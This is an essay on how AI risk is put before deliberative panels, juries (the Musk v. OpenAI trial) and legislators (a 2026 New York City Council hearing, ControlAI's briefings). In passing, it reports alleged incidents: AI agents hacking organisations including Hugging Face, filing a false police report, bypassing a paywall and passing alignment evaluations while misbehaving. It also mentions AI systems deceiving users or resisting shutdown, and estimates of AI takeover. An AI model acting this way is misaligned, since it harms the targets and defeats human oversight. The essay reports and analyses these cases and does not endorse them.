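Small choices of wording also matter. The Program for Public Consultation (2025), which briefs survey respondents before asking for their opinions, described some concerns about AI as "long term or hypothetical", such as criminals or other bad actors taking down energy grids or seizing control of weapons. A campaigner might have called the same dangers urgent, and neither description is neutral.

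### What a comparison group adds

In a *deliberative poll*, researchers question a sample of people before and after they read a briefing, talk in small groups and put questions to experts. The better polls also question similar people who don't take part. Suppose support for a rule rises from 40% to 55% among participants and from 40% to 46% among the others. The event probably accounts for nine points of the 15-point rise, because support rose six points without it. A report by the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2024) on a forum about chatbots, which the lab ran with Meta in October 2023, includes this kind of comparison and a chapter on what participants learned.

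*Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector* (Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues, 2024) reports on a deliberative poll in Norway that included a comparison group. Participants considered whether the authorities should use AI to decide where refugees settle, to help people move from welfare into work, and to inform parole decisions. They learned more about these uses and became more supportive of them overall. Two of the researchers, James Fishkin and Alice Siu, lead the Stanford lab that promotes deliberative polling, so it would be useful for others to repeat the study.

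The comparison group makes it more credible that the event changed people's minds, but it does not show that what they learned was the cause. Participants also met other people, heard their stories and gave the subject far more attention than usual. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* cites experiments on other subjects that tried to separate these influences. A researcher could try this for AI by giving one group the briefing alone and another the briefing with a discussion.

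In October 2025, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab again used comparison groups, in a poll on Colorado's law about AI that makes decisions on matters such as jobs, housing and health care. The lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes the poll, which had 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with comparison groups of 273 and 67. As in Norway, the subject was software that helps to make decisions about people, which is very different from the danger that Soares discussed at Harvard.

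### Why talks and panels moved people in opposite directions

People became more worried after the Harvard talk, while panel members mostly became more favourable to AI. This difference is not enough to conclude that one-sided talks alarm people and balanced discussion calms them.

| Event | Subject | Comparison group | Knowledge test | Change in views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard talk, 2026 | Extinction or permanent loss of power | None | None | Higher estimates of the risk |
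| Belgian panel, 2024 | AI in society | None reported | None reported | More trust, less worry |
| Swiss assembly, 2025 | AI in society | None reported | None reported | More favourable to AI |
| Norwegian poll | AI in public services | Yes | Yes | More support for using AI |

The events differed in subject as well as in balance, so the table can't support that conclusion. Someone who attended both the Harvard talk and the Norwegian poll could, without contradiction, come away more afraid of superhuman AI and more comfortable with the state using simple software in welfare offices. *Deliberation and AI Optimism*, by Arnesen and colleagues, cites earlier findings that deliberative polling can increase optimism about AI, but optimism about chatbots or public services doesn't show what people would think after a balanced discussion of extinction.

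To test the effect of balance, organisers would have to give a panel the subject of extinction from AI, with equal time for someone like Soares and for a sceptic such as Narayanan or Kapoor. The two sides could agree in advance on the briefing and a knowledge test. If members became less worried than a similar group that heard only Soares, balance would be the likely reason. Equal time can make a fringe view look as common as a mainstream one, but that is less of a problem here because AI researchers are widely divided about extinction.

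### What a citizens' assembly could decide

Landemore, in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), proposes that a citizens' assembly reflecting humanity's diversity deliberate on how fast companies should develop the most powerful AI. The assembly would be independent of those companies and of national governments. Smaller plans are further along. In June 2026 an Irish parliamentary committee recommended a citizens' assembly on how the country should deal with AI, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

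Critics of such proposals can reasonably ask how 40 or 60 people could settle a question that divides specialists. *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* gives a partial answer by separating values from technical diagnosis. Assemblies are well suited to deciding what a society values and how much risk it will accept to pursue it. They are poorly suited to investigating an urgent technical incident, partly because they work too slowly.

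The division is sensible, but its parts overlap. Members can't decide how much risk to accept without knowing something about how large it is and how a disaster would happen. The Belgian organisers could leave out how AI works because they were asking for a general vision of the future. An assembly on the pace of development would need to hear how training can go wrong, which safeguards exist and why experts disagree about whether the safeguards will be enough.

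An assembly would also have to convince people who weren't there. They would hear its conclusions without having heard the evidence or changed their minds along with the members. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* suggests that media coverage could bring the members' reasons to the wider public. In Belgium, the organisers invited the press every weekend, but very few journalists came.

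## How AI risk is put before jurors

Jurors hear only the evidence that lawyers offer and the judge admits, so a lawyer may have to explain an AI risk without its most alarming part, or leave the risk out altogether. Judges also normally forbid jurors to look anything up, whereas members of a citizens' panel can ask for another speaker if they think they have heard only one side.

### What a judge lets jurors hear

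In an American federal court, evidence has to be relevant, which means it must make some fact that matters to the case more or less likely. If a patient sues the maker of a surgical robot that cut an artery, evidence that the same robot had slipped before is relevant, but even a careful forecast that a different kind of AI will end civilisation is not.

Under Rule 403 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a judge can exclude relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice, confusion or wasted time substantially outweighs its value as proof. Prejudice is unfair when it tempts jurors to decide for a bad reason, such as fear for their own children. Evidence isn't unfairly prejudicial just because it hurts one side, as most good evidence does.

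Under Rule 702, a lawyer who calls an expert must also persuade the judge that the opinion will probably help the jury, rests on enough facts or data, and comes from reliable methods that the expert has applied reliably to the case. An amendment in December 2023 clarified that the judge must find each of these more likely than not. Some judges had been admitting weakly supported opinions and leaving jurors to decide how much weight to give them.

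Lawyers call this part of the judge's job *gatekeeping*. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), the Supreme Court suggested that judges consider whether anyone has tested the expert's method, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it gives wrong answers and whether the field accepts it. The "more likely than not" standard applies to the reliability of the opinion, not to the size of the risk. In principle, an expert could tell jurors that there is a 5% chance of a disaster if she had a reliable way of arriving at that figure.

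The rule against *hearsay* is another obstacle. Lawyers generally can't use a statement made outside court to prove that the statement is true, because the other side can't question the person who made it. Experts may rely on other people's work if others in their field reasonably do the same, but they can't simply pass on another person's opinion. This rule matters a lot for AI because most published estimates of extinction risk come from surveys, interviews and blog posts.

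If the judge admits an expert's opinion, the other side can cross-examine the expert and call its own. The judge instructs the jurors on the law they must apply, usually at the end of the trial, and those instructions determine whether the expert's testimony matters.

### Stuart Russell's four opinions

Musk claimed he had given OpenAI $38 million to develop AI safely, openly and for everyone's benefit, and that its leaders had betrayed this purpose to make money. His lawyers wanted Russell to explain why safety mattered and why the pursuit of profit might threaten it. OpenAI asked Judge Gonzalez Rogers to exclude all of Russell's testimony.

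She ruled on his four opinions in *Pretrial Order No. 2* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 25 March 2026).

| Russell's opinion | Ruling | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI is a powerful and transformative technology. | Admitted | It relates directly to Musk's theory of the case. |
| Without more investment and understanding, AI poses substantial risks of misuse, systemic effects and malfunction. | Admitted | It relates directly to Musk's theory of the case. |
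| Companies and governments have very strong incentives to pursue AGI despite the risks. | Admitted | Russell has long experience in the field, and he cited huge private investment. |
| If nobody deals with the risks adequately, they could become catastrophic. | Excluded | It relied on other people's estimates of extinction risk, which could unfairly prejudice the jury. |

OpenAI argued that Russell's opinions were irrelevant because he had not examined its safety practices. Gonzalez Rogers disagreed, because general evidence about AI could still help jurors decide whether OpenAI had broken its commitments by pursuing profit. She also saw no unfair prejudice in the opinions she admitted, because Musk had his own for-profit AI company. Jurors frightened of AI would presumably have had little reason to favour one developer over another.

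The parties had argued about the fourth opinion at a hearing on 13 March. Local News Matters reported that OpenAI's lawyer said Russell had estimated a 1–3% risk of extinction each year over ten years, which would add up to roughly 10–26%. The lawyer objected that the estimate had no scientific basis and might make jurors worry about themselves and their families. Musk's lawyers replied that Russell had cited industry leaders' estimates only to support his view that the risk existed, and confirmed that he did not adopt the figures as his own.

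That answer made Russell's position more modest but also made his opinion easier to exclude. Gonzalez Rogers ruled that an expert can't simply relay other people's statements, and that unsupported probabilities of extinction were more likely to prejudice jurors than to inform them. She did not rule out that AI could cause a catastrophe or that an expert could testify about one. Her order also expands AGI as "artificial generative intelligence" instead of "artificial general intelligence", a mistake that even a careful non-specialist can easily make.

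In the same order, Gonzalez Rogers was more accepting of another uncertain number, an estimate by Musk's damages expert, Paul Wazzan, that Musk's contributions accounted for 50–75% of OpenAI's value. OpenAI attacked this too, but she found that Wazzan had adequately explained how he reached it, starting from facts such as Musk's share of OpenAI's early funding. She wrote that the question was not whether she agreed with him. An expert who built an estimate of catastrophic risk from stated evidence would therefore have had a better chance than one who quoted other people's estimates, but would still have had to show that the method was reliable.

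### What the jurors heard about AI

On 30 April, before the jurors came in, the two sides argued about a slide that mentioned the risk of a catastrophic event. Steven Molo, Musk's lead lawyer, said the judge had barred Russell only from putting a number on the risk, Piedmont Exedra reported. Judge Gonzalez Rogers told him that Russell could not discuss catastrophe or extinction at all. Molo protested that "we all could die because of AI", according to NTD. He found it ironic that a company that claimed to care about safety wanted to keep this from the jury, and the judge found it ironic that Musk was building the same technology.

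The judge then repeated that the case was not about AI's safety risks. She added that a federal court might one day hold a trial about those risks (Ortutay, 2026, *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand*). She didn't deny that AI was dangerous. The jurors had to decide whether OpenAI had broken a promise to a donor, which it could have done even if its product was completely safe.

Russell testified on 4 May. According to eWeek's *Stuart Russell's 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk's OpenAI Case* (2026), he described risks including cyber threats, misalignment and "winner-take-all" pressure to reach AGI first, and spoke of a tension between pursuing AGI and safety.

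Local News Matters reports Russell's argument about the race in more detail. AGI could be so valuable that the first companies to build it might control most of the world's economic activity. Each company therefore feels it has to compete, and safety may become a secondary concern, although making AI safe remains "an unsolved scientific problem". Jurors who followed this argument could have explained why a well-meaning company might cut corners. Russell also warned that AI could magnify the efforts of people with evil intent. The press accounts include much less about misalignment, so it is unclear whether anyone told the jury how an AI system could come to pursue the wrong goal.

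OpenAI's cross-examination narrowed what Russell's testimony proved, as eWeek points out. Russell had testified about pressures on the whole industry and had not assessed OpenAI's internal safety policies. A lawyer also asked whether the same financial incentives would apply to Musk, since Tesla was trying to develop AGI. Russell didn't know whether Tesla was doing so, but said that if it was, "then, yes". A lawyer can thus weaken an expert's testimony without disputing it, by showing that it applies equally to the person who hired the expert. Russell also disclosed that his fee was $5,000 an hour (Wang, 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*).

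Musk had already defined AGI for the jurors as AI that is "as smart as any human". He told them that it was close, and that AI would be smarter than any human as soon as the following year, according to AP. His definition is easy to remember but hard to apply. It could mean as smart as an average person or as smart as the cleverest person alive, and the tasks are unspecified, so a juror could not have used it to check whether Musk's forecast had come true.

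The ban on discussing extinction applied to Russell's expert evidence, but jurors had already heard about the danger from Musk. NTD reports that Musk testified earlier in the trial that AI "could also kill everyone". Wang reports that he raised the possibility several times, and that the judge rejected his repeated references to *The Terminator*. Even if his fears were mistaken, they could help explain why he had founded and funded OpenAI. His testimony was not expert evidence that the danger was real, but jurors may find it hard to treat it as evidence of his motives and not of the danger. Oddly, they heard about extinction from a party to the lawsuit and not from the professor who could have explained the argument and its weaknesses.

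### What the jury decided

The judge split the trial into two phases, and the nine jurors advised her on the first, which concerned liability. She could reject their verdict but had said she would probably follow it. Her instructions were 17 pages long, according to Local News Matters' *In the hands of humans*.

To win on his main claim, Musk had to prove that his donations had created a charitable trust and that OpenAI had breached it. Gonzalez Rogers explained that a gift to a hospital for research on a particular disease creates a trust, but a gift to the hospital in general does not. That made the case largely a dispute about what people had said and meant years earlier. Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) quotes her remark that the trial came down to "who the jurors are going to believe".

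The jurors first had to decide whether Musk had sued in time. He sued on 5 August 2024. His claim for breach of trust had a three-year limit, so it was too late if he knew, or should have known, about it before 5 August 2021. His claim for unjust enrichment had a two-year limit, which made the cutoff 5 August 2022. OpenAI pointed out that his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that it had set up its for-profit arm in 2019, according to Schrager in *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*. Musk said he had not objected to Microsoft's early investments and realised something was wrong only after a further deal in 2023.

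The jury found that both claims were filed too late. Chakraborty explains in *Jury Rejects Tech Trust Lawsuit Over Time Limits* that the verdict form then told jurors to skip the remaining questions, including whether OpenAI had done anything wrong. They answered two of the eight questions, according to MLex's *Jury in Musk, OpenAI trial files verdict form with US court* (2026). MLex also describes the verdict as finding that OpenAI had not breached a trust, but the jury never reached that question.

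Russell's reported testimony did not address when Musk learned of OpenAI's plans, so there is no reason to credit or blame him for the verdict. The excluded opinion had no bearing on the dates either. Frightened jurors might have been more willing to give Musk the benefit of the doubt on timing, but that is only a guess. Meanwhile, Wazzan was testifying to the judge alone about how much money Musk should recover. Schrager reports that after an hour the clerk interrupted Wazzan to announce that the jury had reached a verdict.

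### How well jurors follow complex science

Researchers can't experiment freely on real trials, so most of what they know about jurors comes from *mock juries*, in which volunteers watch or read about a trial and reach a verdict. In *Complex Scientific Testimony* (1996), Joel Cooper, Elizabeth Bennett and Holly Sukel showed people a videotaped trial about whether industrial chemicals called PCBs had caused a man's illness. They varied how complicated one scientist's testimony was and how impressive his credentials were. When the testimony was complicated, people found the scientist more persuasive if he had strong credentials. When it was simpler, they relied mainly on what he said, and his credentials made little difference.

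Distinguished scientists disagree about extinction risk from AI, so credentials are little help to jurors in deciding whom to believe. An AI expert who wants jurors to weigh her reasons and not just her job title should explain those reasons simply.

Michael Dann, Valerie Hans and David Kaye tested how well jurors understand difficult evidence and whether aids help. They divided 480 people from a Delaware jury pool into 60 mock juries of eight. The jurors watched a robbery trial in which two experts disagreed about mitochondrial DNA from hairs. People share this kind of DNA with their maternal relatives, so a match narrows down the suspects without identifying one person. Some juries had no aids. Others could take notes, and some of those could also ask the experts questions, use a checklist about the DNA evidence or consult a notebook with the experts' slides and a glossary.

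Most jurors understood the evidence moderately well, though some confused basic terms or drew the wrong conclusions from a match. Jurors who had more education or had taken more science and mathematics courses did better. The aids given to jurors helped only modestly. Hans, Kaye and colleagues concluded in *Science in the Jury Box* (2011) that most jurors can understand and use scientific evidence, but that courts should expect errors.

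Goal misalignment is probably no harder for jurors to understand than mitochondrial DNA, at least in a case about something an AI agent has already done. A checklist for jurors could ask what the developer's scoring measured, what it left out, what the agent had access to and who could have stopped it. Both sides could accept those questions even if they disagreed about the answers.

Studies of real trials suggest that jurors want to ask questions. *Juror Notetaking and Question Asking During Trials* (Larry Heuer and Steven Penrod, 1994) covered 160 trials in 33 states, in which chance determined whether jurors could put questions to witnesses through the judge. Those who could felt better informed, though this doesn't mean they were right, and there was little sign of the harm that lawyers had feared. *Juror Questions During Trial* (Shari Diamond and colleagues, 2006) examined 50 civil trials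 in Arizona, where jurors submitted 829 questions. Many were meant to clarify testimony or to check one witness's account against another's. A juror in Oakland might have wanted to ask Russell what misalignment looks like in practice.

Jurors also have trouble understanding legal instructions. For *Making Legal Language Understandable* (1979), Robert and Veda Charrow played recordings of California's standard civil instructions to people called for jury duty in Maryland and asked them to explain each one in their own words. The participants' explanations left out much of the content. A second group understood more when the instructions used more common words and simpler grammar to express the same legal ideas. In cases involving AI, judges could agree with both sides on plain definitions of terms such as AGI, so that jurors don't have to reconcile witnesses' different definitions.

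Courts also expect each side's expert to expose the other's mistakes, but this may not work. Lora Levett and Margaret Bull Kovera (2008), in *The Effectiveness of Opposing Expert Witnesses for Educating Jurors about Unreliable Expert Evidence*, gave people a written trial in which a defence expert relied on either sound or flawed research. Some also read testimony from an opposing expert, who in one version explained what was wrong with the research. The opposing testimony made people more sceptical of the defence expert whether the research was sound or flawed, and did not make them better at telling the difference.

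If AI experts have the same effect, the side that needs to prove a danger may lose whenever the other side finds someone with a doctorate who disagrees. This is sometimes fair, because the side making a claim should have to prove it. But jurors might respond the same way to a well-documented cyberattack as to a speculative argument about superhuman machines.

### Harm that has not happened yet

The cases in these studies were invented, but the events in them had already taken place. The DNA study also had an objective answer key, so the researchers could score how much jurors had understood, but no such key exists for a juror's estimate of the chance of extinction.

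American courts sometimes let jurors hear predictions. In *Barefoot v. Estelle* (1983), the Supreme Court allowed psychiatrists to tell a Texas jury that a convicted murderer would be dangerous in future, a question the jury had to consider before it could sentence him to death. The American Psychiatric Association had told the Court that such long-term predictions were wrong about two times out of three. The Court replied, in effect, that cross-examination and opposing experts would help jurors spot the bad predictions.

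In *The Effects of Clinical and Scientific Expert Testimony on Juror Decision Making in Capital Sentencing* (2001), Daniel Krauss and Bruce Sales presented some mock jurors with an expert's personal judgement of how dangerous a man was, and others with a prediction based on statistics about similar offenders. The personal judgement influenced jurors more, even after cross-examination or testimony from a competing expert, although statistical predictions of violence tend to be more accurate.

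This is worrying for testimony about AI because predictions of extinction are also personal judgements. A confident expert might persuade jurors more than her evidence justifies, whether she predicts extinction or dismisses the risk. That is a reasonable argument for excluding bare probabilities, as Gonzalez Rogers did, but a weaker one for excluding any mention of catastrophe. An expert can describe how a catastrophe might happen while admitting that nobody knows how likely it is.

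The law on damages also focuses on harm that has occurred. A person who sues for injury usually has to prove that she was probably injured and that the defendant probably caused it, so a 10% chance of a future disaster doesn't entitle her to money. But to prevent harm, a court can issue an *injunction*, an order to stop doing something. The claimant may then have to prove that a serious risk exists, and a risk can be serious even if the disaster will probably never happen.

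### When someone has already been hurt

Lawsuits over injuries from chatbots fit the ordinary pattern better. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Google and Character.AI, a company whose customers chat with invented characters, in a federal court in Florida. Her 14-year-old son had killed himself after months of conversations with one of Character.AI's chatbots. In May 2025 the judge allowed most of her claims to go ahead, including the claim that the product was defectively designed. The court had planned a trial for November 2026, but in January 2026 Garcia and several other families agreed to settle with the companies.

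No lawsuit alleging injury from a chatbot had reached a jury by then, as far as public reports showed. The parents of Adam Raine, the 16-year-old whose death newspapers reported in August 2025, had sued OpenAI in San Francisco, and their case was still pending. OpenAI denied responsibility.

Jurors in such a case could read the conversations, learn what the company knew about the danger and consider whether a safer design was available, all without having to predict anything. They might still find the case hard, because people kill themselves for many reasons and the two sides' experts could disagree about how much the chatbot contributed. But jurors can use what they know about teenagers, grief and faulty products to assess those experts, while they have no comparable experience of superhuman AI.

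Jurors' sympathy is the greater danger in these cases. A grieving parent's testimony is plainly relevant, but it could lead jurors to blame a company before they have considered whether it caused the death. Rule 403 doesn't exclude all upsetting evidence, so a judge would have to admit much of this evidence and instruct jurors to decide causation separately.

### The November 2026 complaint

Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other groups have sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX over harm that they say has already happened and harm they fear. They allege that AI agents hacked or tried to hack outside organisations, including an Australian government health database, and that one filed a false report with the Philadelphia police. They also allege that an agent got past a paywall to reach vote counts in Georgia, which seems much less serious. They argue that these incidents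 show the companies can't control their systems and that the danger will grow. No court has yet tested these allegations.

The groups define several terms in ways that could matter at a trial.

- An *AI agent* goes beyond answering questions and can carry out a series of tasks independently. They take part of this definition from OpenAI's own guide to building agents, which makes it difficult for OpenAI to dispute.
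- *AGI* meets or exceeds human intelligence in "most or all cognitive domains". A system could satisfy "most" years before it satisfied "all".
- *Frontier* systems are those at the leading edge of AI capability. The leading edge moves, so a court order would have to specify which systems it covered and for how long.
- *Loss of control* refers to events in which AI models "acted without human intervention". Read literally, this could include an agent that books a flight while its owner is asleep, exactly as she asked.

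The last of these could confuse a court most. Researchers usually reserve "loss of control" for systems that people can't correct or stop, so a judge who hears of thousands of such events may imagine something far worse than many of them were. The groups could avoid this by separating agents that broke into computers from agents that merely worked alone.

The groups' use of the companies' own statements could help with the problem that defeated Russell's fourth opinion. The hearsay rule generally doesn't stop a party from using an opponent's statements against it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25%, and the groups could probably use that against Anthropic without asking an expert to repeat it. It would be harder to use against Google or Meta. The figure also isn't an estimate of the chance of extinction,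 and admitting it in court wouldn't make an executive's guess more reliable.

The groups also quote Anthropic's filing for its planned share sale, in which the company warns that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Companies include such warnings partly to protect themselves against lawsuits by investors, so they have a reason to mention even remote dangers. Even so, Anthropic would find it hard to argue in court that a danger it had described to investors was imaginary.

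Jurors probably won't decide the groups' lawsuit. The groups are suing in California state court under the Unfair Competition Law for an injunction rather than damages. In *Nationwide Biweekly Administration v. Superior Court* (2020), the California Supreme Court held that there is no right to a jury in such cases. A judge could ask a jury for advice, as Gonzalez Rogers did, but doesn't have to. The groups must also show that they lost money or property because of the companies' conduct. If they can't, the case could end, like Musk's, before anyone rules on how dangerous AI is.

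## How legislators are briefed and what persuades them

In May 2026 Judge Gonzalez Rogers kept talk of extinction out of Russell's testimony. Five months later Julie Menin, the speaker of the New York City Council, began questioning four AI companies by asking how likely the worst case was. Legislators can ask a witness to explain something again, and no judge filters what they hear. They can listen to forecasts, hearsay and slogans from anyone they choose, so what they learn depends a lot on who briefs them and how.

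### Five ways to brief a legislator

| Channel | What it does well | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Sworn hearing | Legislators can compel reluctant witnesses and get their answers on the public record. | Answers are short, and members may already have made up their minds. |
| Private briefing | Legislators can ask basic questions without embarrassment. | Nobody from the other side is there to object. |
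| Written assessment | Authors have room for the evidence and the disagreements. | Few legislators have time to read it. |
| Live demonstration | Legislators see that a system can do something. | One successful run doesn't show how often it succeeds. |
| Tabletop exercise | Officials find out which powers and facts they would lack in a crisis. | The designer's assumptions shape the outcome. |

The chair of a hearing decides much of what members learn from it. The New York State Senate (2026) reports that the first panel at an AI hearing consisted of labour representatives, because the committee sees workers as essential partners in shaping AI. They talked about surveillance at work and automated management. A senator who left after that panel would have seen AI mainly as a workplace problem.

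Some hearings come too late to inform a decision. Hendrix (2025), in *Transcript*, describes a hearing where members of a US House subcommittee argued over a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. Their parent committee had approved the ban a week earlier, and members mostly repeated their parties' positions.

A hearing works better when the explanation relates to a decision members still have to make. Philadelphia councillors were considering how the city should use AI when Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist, told them that developers train chatbots to give answers people find pleasing, which are not necessarily correct (PhillyVoice, *City Council committee holds first hearing on artificial intelligence use in Philadelphia*, 2025). A councillor who understood this could see why a chatbot might be a poor choice for telling residents whether they qualify for a benefit.

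Private meetings suit officials who don't yet know what to ask, because they can admit confusion there. Gothamist's *Does AI in NYC need restrictions?* describes one such meeting in 2023, which attendees called a brainstorm. Manhattan's borough president gathered legislators, academics, campaigners and a Google representative to work out what role local government should play. But voters can't check what anyone tells their representatives in private.

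### The New York City Council hearing

On 5 October 2026, all 51 members of the New York City Council met as a single committee for the first time since 2022 to hear about the dangers of AI. They had 10 bills to consider, according to *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’* (Stan, 2026). The schedule listed 14 panels with dozens of speakers.

Gioino (2026) described the bills in *New York City writes bill to rein in AI* ten days before the hearing, so the hearing did not prompt them. Menin had also made up her mind about the main question before the hearing. *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*, in The Business Times, quotes her as saying beforehand that self-regulation was "not going to work" and that the Council needed to pass its legislation.

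Other council members wanted different things from the hearing. In CBS News' *New York City Council AI hearing on Monday to feature testimony*, Oswald Feliz says he wants New Yorkers to be able to sue AI companies, while Gale Brewer hopes people will learn about subjects far removed from extinction: what a deepfake is, how algorithms work and how they can discriminate.

Jacob Coxon, a former researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, testified voluntarily. He thought it "more likely than not" that humanity would lose control of AI if companies continued on their current path, and said this "could end in human extinction". He said only that extinction might follow, so a councillor who reported that "he thinks we'll probably all die" would have misrepresented his view.

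Coxon also said that "we do not know how to control any AI system yet". This may have puzzled councillors whose staff use chatbots every day, since the chatbots mostly follow instructions. He presumably meant that developers can't guarantee how a system will behave. His most concrete evidence was that AI now writes most of the code at the leading companies and that people no longer check it very carefully. A council could act on that, for example by asking each company what share of its code a person reviews.

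Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, testified under subpoena. According to Gioino, he argued that working on AI safety is "more like psychology than engineering" because developers train or grow these systems instead of designing them. He said companies may therefore think they have solved a problem when they have only applied "duct tape that will fall off later".

The duct tape is a good metaphor because it shows that a repair can pass inspection and fail later, so a company's announcement that it has fixed something should not settle the matter. Kokotajlo gave the example of the agents that broke into Hugging Face. He said they had had "reasonable-looking scores on their alignment evaluations" and that OpenAI took days to find out what they had done. The comparison with psychology is riskier because it may lead listeners to imagine a human mind, although it rightly suggests that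 researchers have to study an AI system's behaviour because they can't read its intentions from a blueprint.

Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind and also under subpoena, put the chance of an AI takeover at "roughly one in three". That is well below Coxon's figure, but the two men may not have meant the same thing by "takeover" and "loss of control", so a councillor could not tell whether they disagreed about the danger or had answered different questions.

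Menin asked how the country should balance developing powerful AI against the technology race with China. According to Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own* (2026), Turner answered that China was not the only potential adversary, because "we are racing to build and grow our own adversary here at home". He added that misaligned AI might one day be more powerful than China.

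Turner's answer was skilful. People who raise China usually mean that slowing down is dangerous, and he used the same fear of a powerful rival to argue that speeding up is dangerous too. But his answer works only for people who already think misalignment is likely. Anyone who doubts that still sees China as the only adversary, and may want to build faster.

Menin then asked the companies to "quantify the risk posed by AI in the worst case catastrophic scenario", according to KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026). Morgan Dwyer, OpenAI's head of policy development and operations, said she didn't know, and that it didn't matter "whether it's 1% or 10% or 20%", because none of these levels was remotely acceptable. She said companies should not train models unless they could make "an extremely strong case" that people could keep the models under control.

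Menin called this "flippant at best". Nobody from Anthropic, Google or Meta offered a figure either, so she concluded that no company there could quantify the risk of something cataclysmic. She called their answers "troubling at best".

Dwyer's "I don't know" was more honest than it sounded. Experts disagree widely about the risk, and Coxon had no better data for his figure than she had. If legislators reward witnesses for giving a number, they will mostly learn which witnesses are willing to give one. The second half of her answer was weaker. Somebody has to decide how much doubt to tolerate, so if the percentage doesn't matter, it is hard to say what would make a case "extremely strong".

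Dwyer had given Menin a standard that OpenAI said companies should meet, which was more useful than a percentage. Menin could have asked whether OpenAI had made such a case for the models that attacked Hugging Face, who had judged it, and whether the Council could read it. These questions have factual answers, and a witness can be punished for answering them falsely under oath.

The day before the hearing, Politico published a remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that "the world should accept some bad things happening" for the benefits of AI. Dugan reports in *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails* that Menin asked why the public should accept this. Dwyer replied that some risks were clearly unacceptable but that OpenAI wanted as many people as possible to benefit from the technology.

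The reply is consistent with her earlier one if Altman's "bad things" stop short of catastrophe, but she didn't say how much harm that would take. A few thousand people losing money to fraud may or may not be acceptable. Elected councillors are well placed to judge, because the question is what a city will tolerate, and technical expertise can't settle that.

Menin also got few direct answers about who would be liable if an AI system caused serious financial harm or death. Google's Alice Friend, who supported a federal framework, repeated a line from her opening statement: "if it's illegal without AI, it's still illegal with AI". That line is easy to remember and true of a fraudster who uses a chatbot, but it is much less useful for misalignment. Laws against hacking generally punish people who break in on purpose, and nobody at OpenAI meant its agents to break into anything. One of the Council's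 bills would cover part of that gap by letting people harmed by AI sue its developers in some circumstances.

When asked about researchers whom OpenAI had reportedly fired for sharing information about rogue agents, Dwyer said she had not been involved and didn't know the reason. She could speak only about the company's policy against retaliation. A subpoena can bring a company to a hearing, but the company usually chooses the witness, and a witness who wasn't involved in an event can truthfully say very little about it.

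The bills included a "kill switch" for shutting down rogue AI systems. In CBS News' *New York City Council holds landmark AI oversight hearing*, Menin says she wanted to ask the companies how one would work and whether it would be effective. Coxon thought such tools might help in the short term but would not be enough, and called for a slowdown in developing the most powerful models. Kokotajlo's evidence suggests one reason to doubt kill switches. People have to know that a system has gone wrong before they can switch it off, and in July OpenAI was slow to recognise its own agents as the attackers.

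Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta conceded a little, saying they supported various safeguards, including third-party evaluation. Anthropic's Logan Graham also welcomed "smart regulation". Councillors can quote these on-the-record statements if the companies later oppose a bill that requires third-party evaluation.

The same Council has regulated AI when members could picture the harm. Common Dreams' *New York City Fights 'Predatory Corporate Tactics' With Ban on Surveillance Pricing* reports that it voted 44 to 5 to stop businesses using personal data and algorithms to charge different customers different prices. One example behind the ban was a television that cost $100 more once the shopper had driven into the store's car park, whereas witnesses who warn about extinction have no example like that to give.

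Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei had briefed the UN Security Council on AI on 23 September, twelve days before the hearing, the Associated Press reported. The City Council had also wanted to hear from the heads of AI companies, but got policy staff and the leader of Anthropic's team for testing dangerous capabilities. The Security Council has far more formal power, since it can bind governments, but the City Council was in a better position to press for answers. Diplomats on the Security Council speak for their governments, any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution, and nobody there could have subpoenaed Altman.

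### ControlAI's private briefings in Britain

ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for a ban on superintelligent AI, has relied on private meetings. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez (2026) describes more than 150 meetings she held with British parliamentarians and their staff between September 2024 and February 2026. Of these, 140 were first briefings, including 14 with staff alone. Members of the House of Commons accounted for 42%, members of the House of Lords for 35%, and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures for most of the rest.

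Her account is useful because few people have explained AI risk to so many legislators and written down what happened. British MPs have small teams, often of two to five people, and must have something to say about everything from bus routes to defence. García Martínez found that MPs were surprised to hear that when an AI system deceives its users or resists being shut down, no engineer has programmed it to do so. A legislator who assumes that an engineer did, as some members of the public do, may expect the behaviour to be easy to fix.

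One parliamentarian stopped García Martínez halfway through an explanation to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" The parliamentarian complained of going home very aware but still not knowing what to do. García Martínez now mentions possible next steps much earlier. She found that a lawmaker's party made less difference than she had expected and their background mattered more, for example whether they had studied computer science or worked on problems that require international cooperation, such as climate change.

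ControlAI asks each parliamentarian to support its public *Campaign Statement*. The statement reports that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority. It says that specialised AI is beneficial but that superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security", and it calls on the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems. By February 2026 more than 100 parliamentarians had signed up.

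ControlAI got people to sign a statement containing the word "extinction", although staff and MPs had told it at the start that nobody would. Extinction came last in the two large message tests with the public, and a campaigner who had seen those tests might have advised ControlAI to drop the word. But an MP who meets two committed briefers has much more time to ask questions than someone reading a paragraph in a survey, and may also like being among the first to take up an important subject.

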